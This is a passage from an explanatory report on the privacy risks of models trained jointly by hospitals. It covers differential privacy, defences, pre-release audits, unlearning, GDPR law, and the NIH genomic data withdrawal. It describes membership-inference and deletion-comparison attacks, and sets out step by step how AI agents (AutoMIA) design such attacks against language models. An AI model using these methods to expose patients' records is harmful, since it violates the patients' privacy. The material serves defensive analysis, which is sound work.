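| Task | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health texts | 92.0% | 88.3% at an epsilon of 1, 80.6% at 0.1 |
| COVID-19 images | 96.7% | 95.6% at an epsilon of 1.9, 89.4% at 0.5 |
| Medical images, two parties | 78.6% | 75.6% at an epsilon of 2,000, 55.2% at 100 |
| Continuing a text | 61.0% | 39.1% at an epsilon of 2 |

Some of these comparisons isolate the effect of noise better than others. The COVID-19 model reached 98.7% at an epsilon of 5, two points more than without noise. Noise is unlikely to improve a model that much, so the versions may have differed in other ways too. In the third row, the figure without noise is for a model trained on pooled data. The two language models differ in design and training data as well as in noise.

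VaultGemma lost most on factual knowledge, answering 11% of trivia questions correctly, against 40% for Gemma 3. This makes sense, since a fact that occurs in only a few documents looks much like a private detail. Its developers judged it about as capable overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier. They also tested it with about a million passages from its training data, and it did not reproduce any of them.

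The same trade-off affects rare patients, whose records often have large gradients because the model does not yet predict them well. If a gradient is eight times as long as the limit, clipping removes seven eighths of its length. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review, warns that the noise may reduce accuracy more for under-represented groups. If a partnership formed because no hospital had enough patients with a rare disease, accuracy for those patients matters most, and an average over all patients can hide a drop in it.

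Training also takes longer, because the program has to calculate a gradient for every record separately. In *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025), training took 4.1 times as long.

Many developers choose a large epsilon to preserve accuracy. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) states that an epsilon below 1 typically makes complex risk models no better than guessing, and uses about 13.4. It argues that the main threat in federated learning is a server that tries to reconstruct the exact inputs. That may justify the choice if reconstruction is the only concern, but it does not address a partner that already has a patient's record and wants to know whether another hospital has it too. For this kind of membership inference, an epsilon of 13.4 allows the partner's odds that the record was used in training to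 rise by a factor of about 660,000.

### Measures without a guarantee

Other measures cost less accuracy, but researchers can only test them against attacks they know.

**Regularisation** discourages a model from fitting its training records too closely, for example by stopping training early. It narrows the difference in error that the simplest attacks use, but an attacker that poisons the data can partly get around it, as Tramèr and colleagues found with their cap on each record's loss. In federated learning, the attacker does not need an overfitted final model. Bai and colleagues note that most such defences aim to make the final model safe, but a participant can compare a record's loss from round to round.

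**Clipping without noise** is less demanding than DP-SGD but unreliable. Noor and colleagues tried it on the same email addresses and phone numbers. The table shows how often items had to occur in the training data before they could extract at least half of them.

| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 times | 50 times | Never |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 times | 20 times | Never |
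| Gemma-3-1B | 50 times | 50 times | Never |
| VaultGemma-1B | Never | Never | Never |

"Never" means not within 50 repetitions. Clipping helped a lot with one model and made no visible difference to another, so a partnership could not have known in advance how much clipping would help.

**Compression** means sending only part of each update. It stopped the attack on chemical fragments, but a participant that knows which parameters the parties selected can adapt the attack. Compression also doesn't address what the finished model has learned.

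**Masking the confidence scores** can work very well against attacks that use them. Wang and colleagues' defence uses a classifier to recognize members from the model's scores, as an attacker would, and changes the scores until this classifier fails, without changing which class scores highest. This reduced the attacks' accuracy to about 50%, the same as guessing, and did not make the predictions less accurate. On small photographs, it added 1.1 seconds to an encrypted prediction that took 3.3 seconds.

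Even with masking, the predicted class reveals information about membership. An attacker can guess that every correctly diagnosed patient is a member, or could alter a record slightly in many ways and count how often the predicted class changes. Masking can also create a new leak. Wang and colleagues found that the original procedure needed different numbers of attempts for members and non-members, so anyone who could count the attempts learned something about membership. They made the number of attempts constant to prevent this.

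**Offering queries instead of parameters** is necessary for masking, since anyone with the parameters can calculate the original scores. It also withholds the neuron activations that Jayaraman and Evans used to infer ethnicity. Limiting the number of queries would hinder attacks that need hundreds of predictions, such as those that infer a hospital's overall mix of patients.

Such a limit does little to protect an individual target. The likelihood-ratio attack needs the real model's prediction for only one record, and that query looks like ordinary use because A is supposed to ask the model about patients. In ordinary federated learning, the limit can't be imposed on participants because they receive the parameters in every round.

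**New defences for federated learning** mostly protect the parties from the server. *FISGuard* (Jiang and Shen, 2026) defends against ProjRes, the attack that checks whether a text's list of numbers fits the update from a single batch. FISGuard compresses these long lists to much shorter ones, using a method the parties fix in advance with public data. The lists from a batch can then fill the whole of this smaller space, so every text fits, whether or not it was in the batch. In most tests on two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, this reduced the attack's AUC to nearly 0.5, with little loss in the models' accuracy.

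Masking predictions would not have stopped ProjRes, which doesn't use them. FISGuard removes a trace from the updates, but the finished model can still fit its training texts better than other texts, and a participant can test for that using the model's predictions.

Bai and colleagues propose a defense that several parties carry out together. In each round, every member of the group trains on only some of the classes, so it uses each of its records less often, while the group still covers all the classes. The members also add noise to their updates, and this noise cancels out when the server combines the updates. Bai and colleagues report that the defense considerably weakened seven attacks, with a small loss of accuracy.

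The cancelling noise hides a party's update from the server, but a participant that sees only the combined model receives it without noise. If there are only two hospitals, each can also work out the other's noise, because it is the exact opposite of its own. Protection against a curious participant therefore has to come from training on each record less often. Bai and colleagues found that when only some parties use an ordinary defence, it can make their records easier to tell apart from those of undefended parties, because the models of the two groups behave differently.

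### Testing the model before release

Institutions that let researchers analyse confidential data face a similar decision. In a secure research environment, also called a trusted research environment, approved researchers work with health records on a protected computer system, and staff check every result before it leaves. The staff have established rules for checking tables and regressions, but they cannot tell by looking at a trained model's million parameters whether these reveal information about a patient. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found no mature procedures for checking trained models, only manual checks that were probably inadequate.

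Some trusted research environments did not let models out at all, which prevented other researchers from repeating the work. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) presents SACRO-ML, a set of programs that run attacks on a model before its release, including the likelihood-ratio attack. It can also assess a planned model before training, so that researchers can avoid training one that would fail. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) covers checks for decision trees and related models, and refers to release guidelines by Jefferson and colleagues.

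A partnership could adapt these checks, but a realistic test of what A can learn about B needs A's records, B's records and the finished model in one place. This is not a problem for the research environments, whose staff can see all the data and have no interest in attacking it. The parties could ask an independent auditor to run the test on a protected system, or run it under secure computation, which would take a lot of computing power if the test involves many shadow models. B could also test its own records with substitute data in place of A's, but this might underestimate what A can learn.

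The test could work like this:

1. Before training, each party sets aside a random selection of the patients it would otherwise have submitted. All records of the same patient stay together. If a party set aside its newest patients instead, the attack might only detect the year of treatment.
2. The parties train the model without giving it to any participant.
3. The auditor takes the position of each participant in turn and attacks the others' records, using everything that this participant would have, including its own data in every shadow model. The auditor repeats the attacks with poisoned records, and with several participants working together.
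4. For membership inference, the auditor reports how many members each attack finds at a low false-positive rate, separately for every party.
5. For attribute inference, the auditor compares each attack with the best imputation from the attacking party's own records, and compares the results for submitted patients with those for the patients set aside.

The auditor should report results for each party as well as an overall figure. If ten hospitals supply equal numbers of records and an attack finds 2% of all members, it may find 2% at every hospital, or 20% at one and none at the others. Exposure can also vary among patients within a hospital, so the auditor should report separate results for the most exposed records. The auditor has to choose these records before seeing their results on the real model, for example by measuring how much each record affects the shadow models. Otherwise the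 group will include ordinary records that got a high score by chance.

If the parties train a language model, the auditor should also try to extract text directly. Noor and colleagues found that a strong sign of membership did not reliably show which addresses and phone numbers they could extract.

A small hospital can test only for crude leaks. If a hospital sets aside 10,000 patients, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% will flag about ten of them (usually between 4 and 17), so the auditor can roughly estimate the rate. If a small hospital sets aside 300 and the attack flags none, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Setting patients aside also leaves less data for training.

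In federated learning, every participant already has the model when training ends, so testing the model then can't protect the parties from one another. The test can still help them decide whether to publish the model. To protect themselves from one another, they would have to do a trial run on less sensitive data and test the result first, or train under secure computation.

If the model fails the test, the parties may add noise or remove some columns, train again and repeat the test. Each repeat gives a leaky model another chance to pass by luck. If each of ten leaky versions has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. The parties should keep a second group of unused records to test the final version, and should not hand out the versions that failed.

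Passing a test shows only that certain attacks, with certain data, found little in one version of the model. A participant could still learn more if it has more records than the auditor assumed, knows something unusual about a patient, or keeps a copy of the model and uses an attack invented after the test.

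## Why can the risk not be removed once the model is public?

Suppose the hospitals test their joint model, find little leakage and put the parameters on a public website. Two years later, someone develops an attack that identifies many of B's patients. The hospitals can take the file down, retrain the model without those patients or release a version with more noise, but other people will still have copies of the original.

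There are three arguments that the risk is permanent: nobody can recall the copies, attacks improve while the model stays the same, and an accurate model may have to reveal something about its training data. The first two apply to every published model, but the third depends on theorems that hold only for some kinds of data.

### The files NIH took down

After Homer and colleagues showed that a list of variant frequencies can reveal who took part in a genetic study, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) removed such lists from the public parts of its databases on 25 August 2008. An NIH fact sheet (2008) explained that researchers, who had been able to download the files freely, would now have to apply for access and agree to keep the data confidential. NIH's *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008) extended this rule to studies already online as well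 as future ones.

Neither document mentions the copies people had already downloaded, and neither contains a request to delete them. NIH did acknowledge that the same kind of data was also available in journal articles, conference presentations and other institutions' databases.

Ten years later, NIH reversed most of the change. Eric Green, who directed its genome institute, explained why in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (2018). Scientists had kept publishing such results throughout, and others had built popular public databases of them. NIH knew of no case in which anyone had used the results to match a person to a study, except in research meant to show that this was possible. Most of these results have been open again since May 2019. According to NIH's *Genomic Summary Results (GSR) Update FAQs* (2019), institutions can restrict access to a study's results if the study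 covers, for example, an isolated population or a stigmatizing condition.

In its more recent plans, NIH accepts that it cannot control earlier releases. Its proposal for new rules on controlled access (NIH, 2025) would require researchers to assess the risk of data they had already shared, but not to place those data under controlled access. NIH also suggested that summary results typically need no access controls.

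So the withdrawal made new copies harder to get but did not affect old ones. No known harm followed, but that is only mildly reassuring, since anyone can run Homer's test in private. A joint model of patients with a stigmatizing disease would also be closer to NIH's exceptions than to its general rule.

Hospitals that share the parameters only with one another are in a better position, because they know who has a copy and their contract can require each of them to delete it when the partnership ends. But they cannot check that a partner has done so, since it could keep a backup that the others can't see.

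### Better attacks on an unchanged model

In 2008, NIH reassured the public that an attacker would need at least 10,000 variants from a person's genome, and that few people outside research used the technology to obtain them. Tens of millions of people have since bought DNA tests that read hundreds of thousands of variants. An attacker could now look up many more people in the same 2008 files.

Attack methods have improved too. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss threshold from 2017 did no better than guessing, while the likelihood-ratio attack from 2022 identified 7% of members on the same kind of model. A partnership that tested such a model with a loss threshold and published it in 2018 would have seen no problem. Four years later, if the new attack had flagged a record, the odds that the record was in the training data would have risen by a factor of 70.

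The publisher cannot reduce this risk after release. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that the success of the likelihood-ratio attack is closely related to the ratio of the model's loss on new data to its loss on training data. Every copy of the model has the same parameters and therefore the same ratio.

Newer attacks aren't always stronger. The robust membership inference attack (RMIA) mainly reduced the computation attacks need. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes it as about as powerful as the likelihood-ratio attack with far fewer reference models. However, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* found that the likelihood-ratio attack performed better on a small language model when the attacker had enough reference models, especially at low false-positive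 rates.

*ImpMIA* (2025) includes a test with candidate pictures from a mixture of sources. The table compares RMIA with Attack-R, another attack that uses reference models. CINIC-10 is a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

| Data | AUC, Attack-R | AUC, RMIA | Members found at a 0.01% false-positive rate, Attack-R | Members found at a 0.01% false-positive rate, RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
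| CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 10.1% | 10.8% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 3.3% | 0.3% |

RMIA has the higher AUC on all three collections, but on two of them it finds far fewer members at the strict cutoff. This matters little to someone who already has the model, because they can run both attacks. They can also run new attacks as they are developed, so the best attack available to them can only get better.

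### Attacks designed by AI

AI systems have begun to design attacks as well. Tran, Kotevska and Xiong (2026), in *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)*, set up a group of AI agents that search for new ways to calculate a membership score from a model's output. The search works like this:

1. One agent proposes an idea in plain language. It either looks for something new or modifies an idea that has worked well.
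2. Another agent turns the idea into a program.
3. The system runs the program on texts whose membership it knows and measures how well the scores separate members from non-members.
4. An agent analyses the result and stores it, so that later proposals can build on it.

Tran and colleagues allowed 100 designs per search and five minutes to run each one, so running the designs took at most about eight hours per search. The agents used a language model whose parameters anyone can download. For each target, Tran and colleagues chose the best design and tested it on different texts. The next table compares this design with an attack that human researchers published in 2025. Both attacks use only the text that the target model generates.

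| Target model | Texts | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate, human design | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate, AI design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Scientific preprints | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Program code | 2.2% | 13.4% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Biomedical papers | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| OPT, 7 billion parameters | Scientific preprints | 2.0% | 9.2% |
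| OPT, 7 billion parameters | Program code | 11.2% | 12.7% |
| OPT, 7 billion parameters | Biomedical papers | 1.2% | 11.1% |

The AI design did better in all six cases, though some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. It is less clear what the attacks detected. *CheckMIABench* found no attack on Pythia with an AUC significantly better than guessing. If the members and non-members in Tran and colleagues' texts differed in topic or style, the agents may have learned to recognize that difference instead of traces of training.

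*AutoMIA* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for models that process both pictures and text. Its advantage over the best human design depended heavily on the target model. In tests with short texts, it raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.82 on one model but only from 0.809 to 0.810 on another. The agents improved their attacks using scores from the target dataset itself, so the results may look better than they would on new data.

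Both searches need examples of members and non-members. An outsider often has neither, but a participant has the records it submitted and the ones it held back. It could therefore have an AI system design an attack for a particular joint model and test the attack on that model.

Attacks can improve only up to a limit, because Neyman and Pearson's theorem shows that no attack can do better than one that uses the exact likelihood ratio. Nobody can calculate that ratio for a large neural network, so nobody knows how far today's attacks are from the limit. The limit can also rise if attackers get more outside information. If hospital C's records leaked, anyone could account for C's contribution to the model, as A can already account for its own.

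### Why deleting a record does not help

A patient who learns about a new attack may ask B to remove their record from the model. The simplest way is to delete the record and train again from the start. This takes a lot of computation for large models, so researchers have developed methods that need less, known as machine unlearning. One method divides the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one model.

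Even perfect retraining does not change existing copies of the old model. Anyone who kept a copy can still test whether the patient's record was in the model's training data. If the hospitals also publish the new model, that person can compare the two.

Comparing an average before and after one person's data is withdrawn gives that person's exact value. Suppose 1,000 patients stayed in hospital for an average of 5.2 days. One patient withdraws their data, and the hospital publishes a new average of 5.18018 days for the remaining 999. The two totals are 5,200 and 5,175 days, so the patient who withdrew stayed for 25 days.

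*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that a similar comparison works for trained models, even if the attacker can only query them. The attacker trains a shadow model and further versions that each leave out one record. They run each omitted record through the full shadow model and the version trained without it, then compare the confidence scores. They do the same for records that were in neither version. The attacker uses these examples to train a classifier to recognize when a record has been deleted, then applies it to the real models.

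On one decision tree that fitted new data about as well as its training data, an ordinary membership attack had an AUC of about 0.5, the same as guessing. Comparing the models from before and after a deletion raised the AUC to 0.89. So a patient whose record was hard to detect in the original model may become easy to identify because they asked for its deletion. The comparison also worked when several records were deleted at once, and when the owner added new records at the same time.

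The comparison is probably less reliable for a large neural network that the hospitals retrain from new random numbers, since its predictions change somewhat even if the data stay the same. Chen and colleagues found that publishing only the predicted class, making the confidence scores less extreme or training with differential privacy prevented their attack, but publishing only the highest confidence score did not. The hospitals can impose the first two measures only on a query service.

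*Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) presents attacks on classifiers, regressions and language models. These attacks identify which record someone deleted, or reconstruct parts of it. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) examines cases in which removing one person's data exposes others who did not request deletion. Suppose a model reveals the average drug dose of the only two patients with a rare disease. If one of them withdraws and the hospital retrains the model perfectly without their data, the new average is the other patient's dose.

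Chourasia and Shah (2022) also point out in *Forget Unlearning* that people may decide to withdraw because of what a published model reveals. For example, if a model exposes a patient's inherited disease, the patient and their relatives may all withdraw. Retraining removes their records, but the absence of the whole family can still point to the patient. Chourasia and Shah conclude that a deleted record is private only if the original model already protected it before the deletion.

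### When accuracy requires a leak

Mathematicians have proved that, for some kinds of data, any model the hospitals publish that is accurate about patients in general must reveal something about at least one patient.

Dwork, Smith and colleagues (2015) proved one such result for lists of averages in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*. Their attack works even if the publisher distorts the averages. A simple case shows why. With d independent attributes and n records, a member's score in the test for averages lies √(d/n) standard deviations above a non-member's. Now suppose the publisher adds independent noise to each average, with a standard deviation of α times the spread among individuals. The record still pulls each average by the same amount, but the random variation is larger, so the gap becomes

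√(d/(n + α²n²))

With 1,000 records, 10,000 attributes and an α of 0.1, the gap falls from 3.2 to about 0.95. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test identifies 1.6% of members instead of 53%. But any fixed amount of noise fails if the publisher releases enough averages. With a million averages and the same noise, the gap is 9.5, and the test identifies practically every member.

The theorem also covers publishers that distort the averages in cleverer ways, as long as the errors stay small on average. In that case it guarantees only that the attack identifies some members, on the order of 1/α² of them. It could not guarantee more, because the publisher could choose 100 of the 1,000 records at random and publish only their averages, with errors of about 10% of the spread. The attack could not then identify the other 900 people, because the published averages would not depend on their records.

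The attacker needs the target's full record and, for comparison, as little as one record from someone else in the same population. The proof assumes that the attributes vary independently and that the publisher does not already know the population averages. A publisher that knew the averages could release them without using the records.

Genetic data meets these conditions fairly well, but many joint models do not. For averages of 30 attributes from 10,000 patients, the gap is only 0.05 even without noise, so the theorem does not rule out releasing them safely. A model that predicts one outcome also may not reveal accurate averages of thousands of attributes.

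*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) measures how far a predictive model memorizes a record. It takes the probability that the model gives the correct answer for the record after training on all the data, and subtracts the probability that it does so after training on all the data except that record. This difference also measures leakage, because an attacker can guess that the record was in the training data whenever the model answers correctly.

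Feldman's argument concerns data with many rare kinds of cases. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 training patients are each the only one of their kind, and that each kind accounts for one in 20,000 future patients, so that together they account for 10%. If the model learns from each single record, it may be right about 90% of these future patients; otherwise its predictions may be no better than guesses, and right about 50%. Ignoring the single records would lower its overall accuracy by 4 percentage points. Some of the 2,000 may be oddities that will never occur again, but the training program has no way to identify them, so the most accurate strategy is to fit all 2,000.

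Differential privacy limits this kind of memorization and therefore its benefit. With an epsilon of 0.1, one record can change the probability of a correct answer by at most 5 percentage points, so the single records in the example could improve overall accuracy by at most half a point instead of 4. With an epsilon of 1, the limit is 46 points, so the full improvement is possible in principle.

The argument does not apply if most patients belong to a few common groups, if a simple rule predicts the rare cases as well as the common ones, or if the model has already learned about the rare cases from public data. It also concerns only the outcome, so a model may have to memorize that an unusual patient had a stroke, but not the patient's address.

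In *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2021), Brown, Bun and colleagues describe tasks in which an accurate model must retain even irrelevant details. In one of them, the members of each group share certain attributes and differ randomly in all the others. If the training data contain only one member of a group, nobody can tell which of that member's attributes are shared. To recognize the next member, the model has to retain nearly all of them, including those that turn out not to matter. This holds for every training method and every type of model.

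Brown and colleagues constructed these tasks for the proof, though the tasks resemble simple versions of completing a text or labelling a picture. They proved that the model contains the information, but not that an attacker with a realistic amount of computing power could extract it. They did extract it from some small models trained on artificial data.

The theorems explain why better training methods cannot always remove the conflict between accuracy and privacy, but they do not show that a given hospital model leaks. Someone would have to check whether the model's training data meet the theorems' conditions, or attack the model, to find out.

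### What still limits the risk

The hospitals can put a lasting limit on the risk before release by training the model with differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the probability of releasing a model from any given set. Each answer that a later analysis might give corresponds to a set of possible models, so the same limit applies to that answer, as it does for membership inference. This holds even for attacks that nobody has thought of yet, whatever outside information they use.

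This bound limits only how much the model adds to what an attacker already knows. It also depends on the noise staying unpredictable, because anyone who later works out the random numbers used in training can subtract the noise.

The hospitals also cannot tighten the bound afterwards. If they publish a model with an epsilon of 8 and then a better-protected one with an epsilon of 1, the epsilons for a patient whose record is in both add up to 9. Retraining the model to honour deletion requests can also weaken the bound for the patients who remain. If the hospitals publish a model with an epsilon of 1 and then retrain it ten times with an epsilon of 1 each time, patients who stayed in throughout may end up with a total of 11. A patient who left after the first model keeps the original bound of 1, provided that the later versions do not use that patient's data.

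A query service gives the hospitals another kind of control, because they can close it, limit who uses it, give less detailed answers or correct a fault. Closing it does not erase the answers that people have saved. The likelihood-ratio attack needs only one answer about the patient, and the attacker can analyse that answer again years later with better shadow models. But if nobody asked about a patient while the service was open, there is no direct way to test that patient's record after it closes, unless someone has used many queries to train a close imitation of the model.

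Some data also becomes less sensitive over time. A drug company wants to hide which compounds it is testing, but patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after filing, so a model that resists attacks for a few years may be enough for the company. But a patient's HIV status stays sensitive for life, and a genome also reveals something about the patient's children. Hospitals therefore have more reason than drug companies to worry about attacks that do not exist yet.

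### Is the published model personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, so it does not cover an anonymous model. If a model is personal data, everyone who stores or uses it needs a legal basis and has duties towards the patients.

In Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, rejected the view that a trained model is always anonymous because it consists only of parameters. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries must both be insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

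The Board lists membership inference and attribute inference among the attacks that developers should test, and it expects stricter tests for a public model than for one that only a company's employees can use. But it gives no number for "insignificant", so developers could interpret the word differently. Suppose everyone in the training data has the same disease, and an attack identifies 5% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The model's owner could call the risk insignificant because the attack misses 95% of the patients, while a patient could disagree because a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 50 and membership reveals the disease.

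This test doesn't cover the smoker who never visited any of the hospitals, because it concerns only people whose data went into the model. But if an insurer uses the model to estimate his risk, the estimate is information about an identified person, so the insurer has to follow the GDPR when using it.

The regulation's preamble requires authorities to consider the technology available at the time and technological developments. A model may therefore be anonymous when the hospitals publish it but stop being anonymous when someone finds a better attack. The hospitals would then be responsible for personal data they can no longer control.

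Whether data are personal can also depend on who holds them. *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in September 2025, concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors. The agency replaced their names with codes that only it could trace back to them, and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The Court held that such data are personal for a recipient only if it has reasonable means to identify the people. But the agency could identify them, so it had to judge its duty to inform them from its own position at the time it collected the comments.

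The same reasoning would be relevant to a joint model, although the case was not about AI models. A software company with no patient records may be unable to connect the parameters to anyone. But Hospital A has its own records and knows many of the patients by name, so the same parameters could be personal data for A. B cannot rely on the software company's inability to identify patients when B gives the model to A or releases it to the public, because a public release also gives A access.

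In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organization merely because somebody else could identify the person. The member states rejected this change in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026. They want to keep the existing definition, and the EU's data protection authorities had also objected to the new one, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that the member states want new wording on when a person counts as identifiable, which could still affect how authorities treat models.

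The member states cannot settle the matter alone. Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed on its position, and Tar (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers target February 2027 for vote on digital simplification laws* that its members were aiming for a committee vote in February 2027. The old definition therefore still applies in December 2026.

If the model is personal data, a patient may have a right to erasure under the GDPR. B must then erase the data it holds and tell everyone it gave them to, unless telling them is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If B made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to inform others using them that the patient wants copies deleted. B can write to nine partners if the model is shared among ten hospitals, but if thousands of strangers have downloaded it, B can do little more than post a notice.

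Authorities can go further against an organization they can reach. The Board's opinion mentions that they could order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models in 2021, which was possible because Everalbum had the models itself. An order to hospital B would not remove a copy from a stranger's laptop, and if B published a retrained model to comply with the patient's request, the stranger could compare it with the old one.
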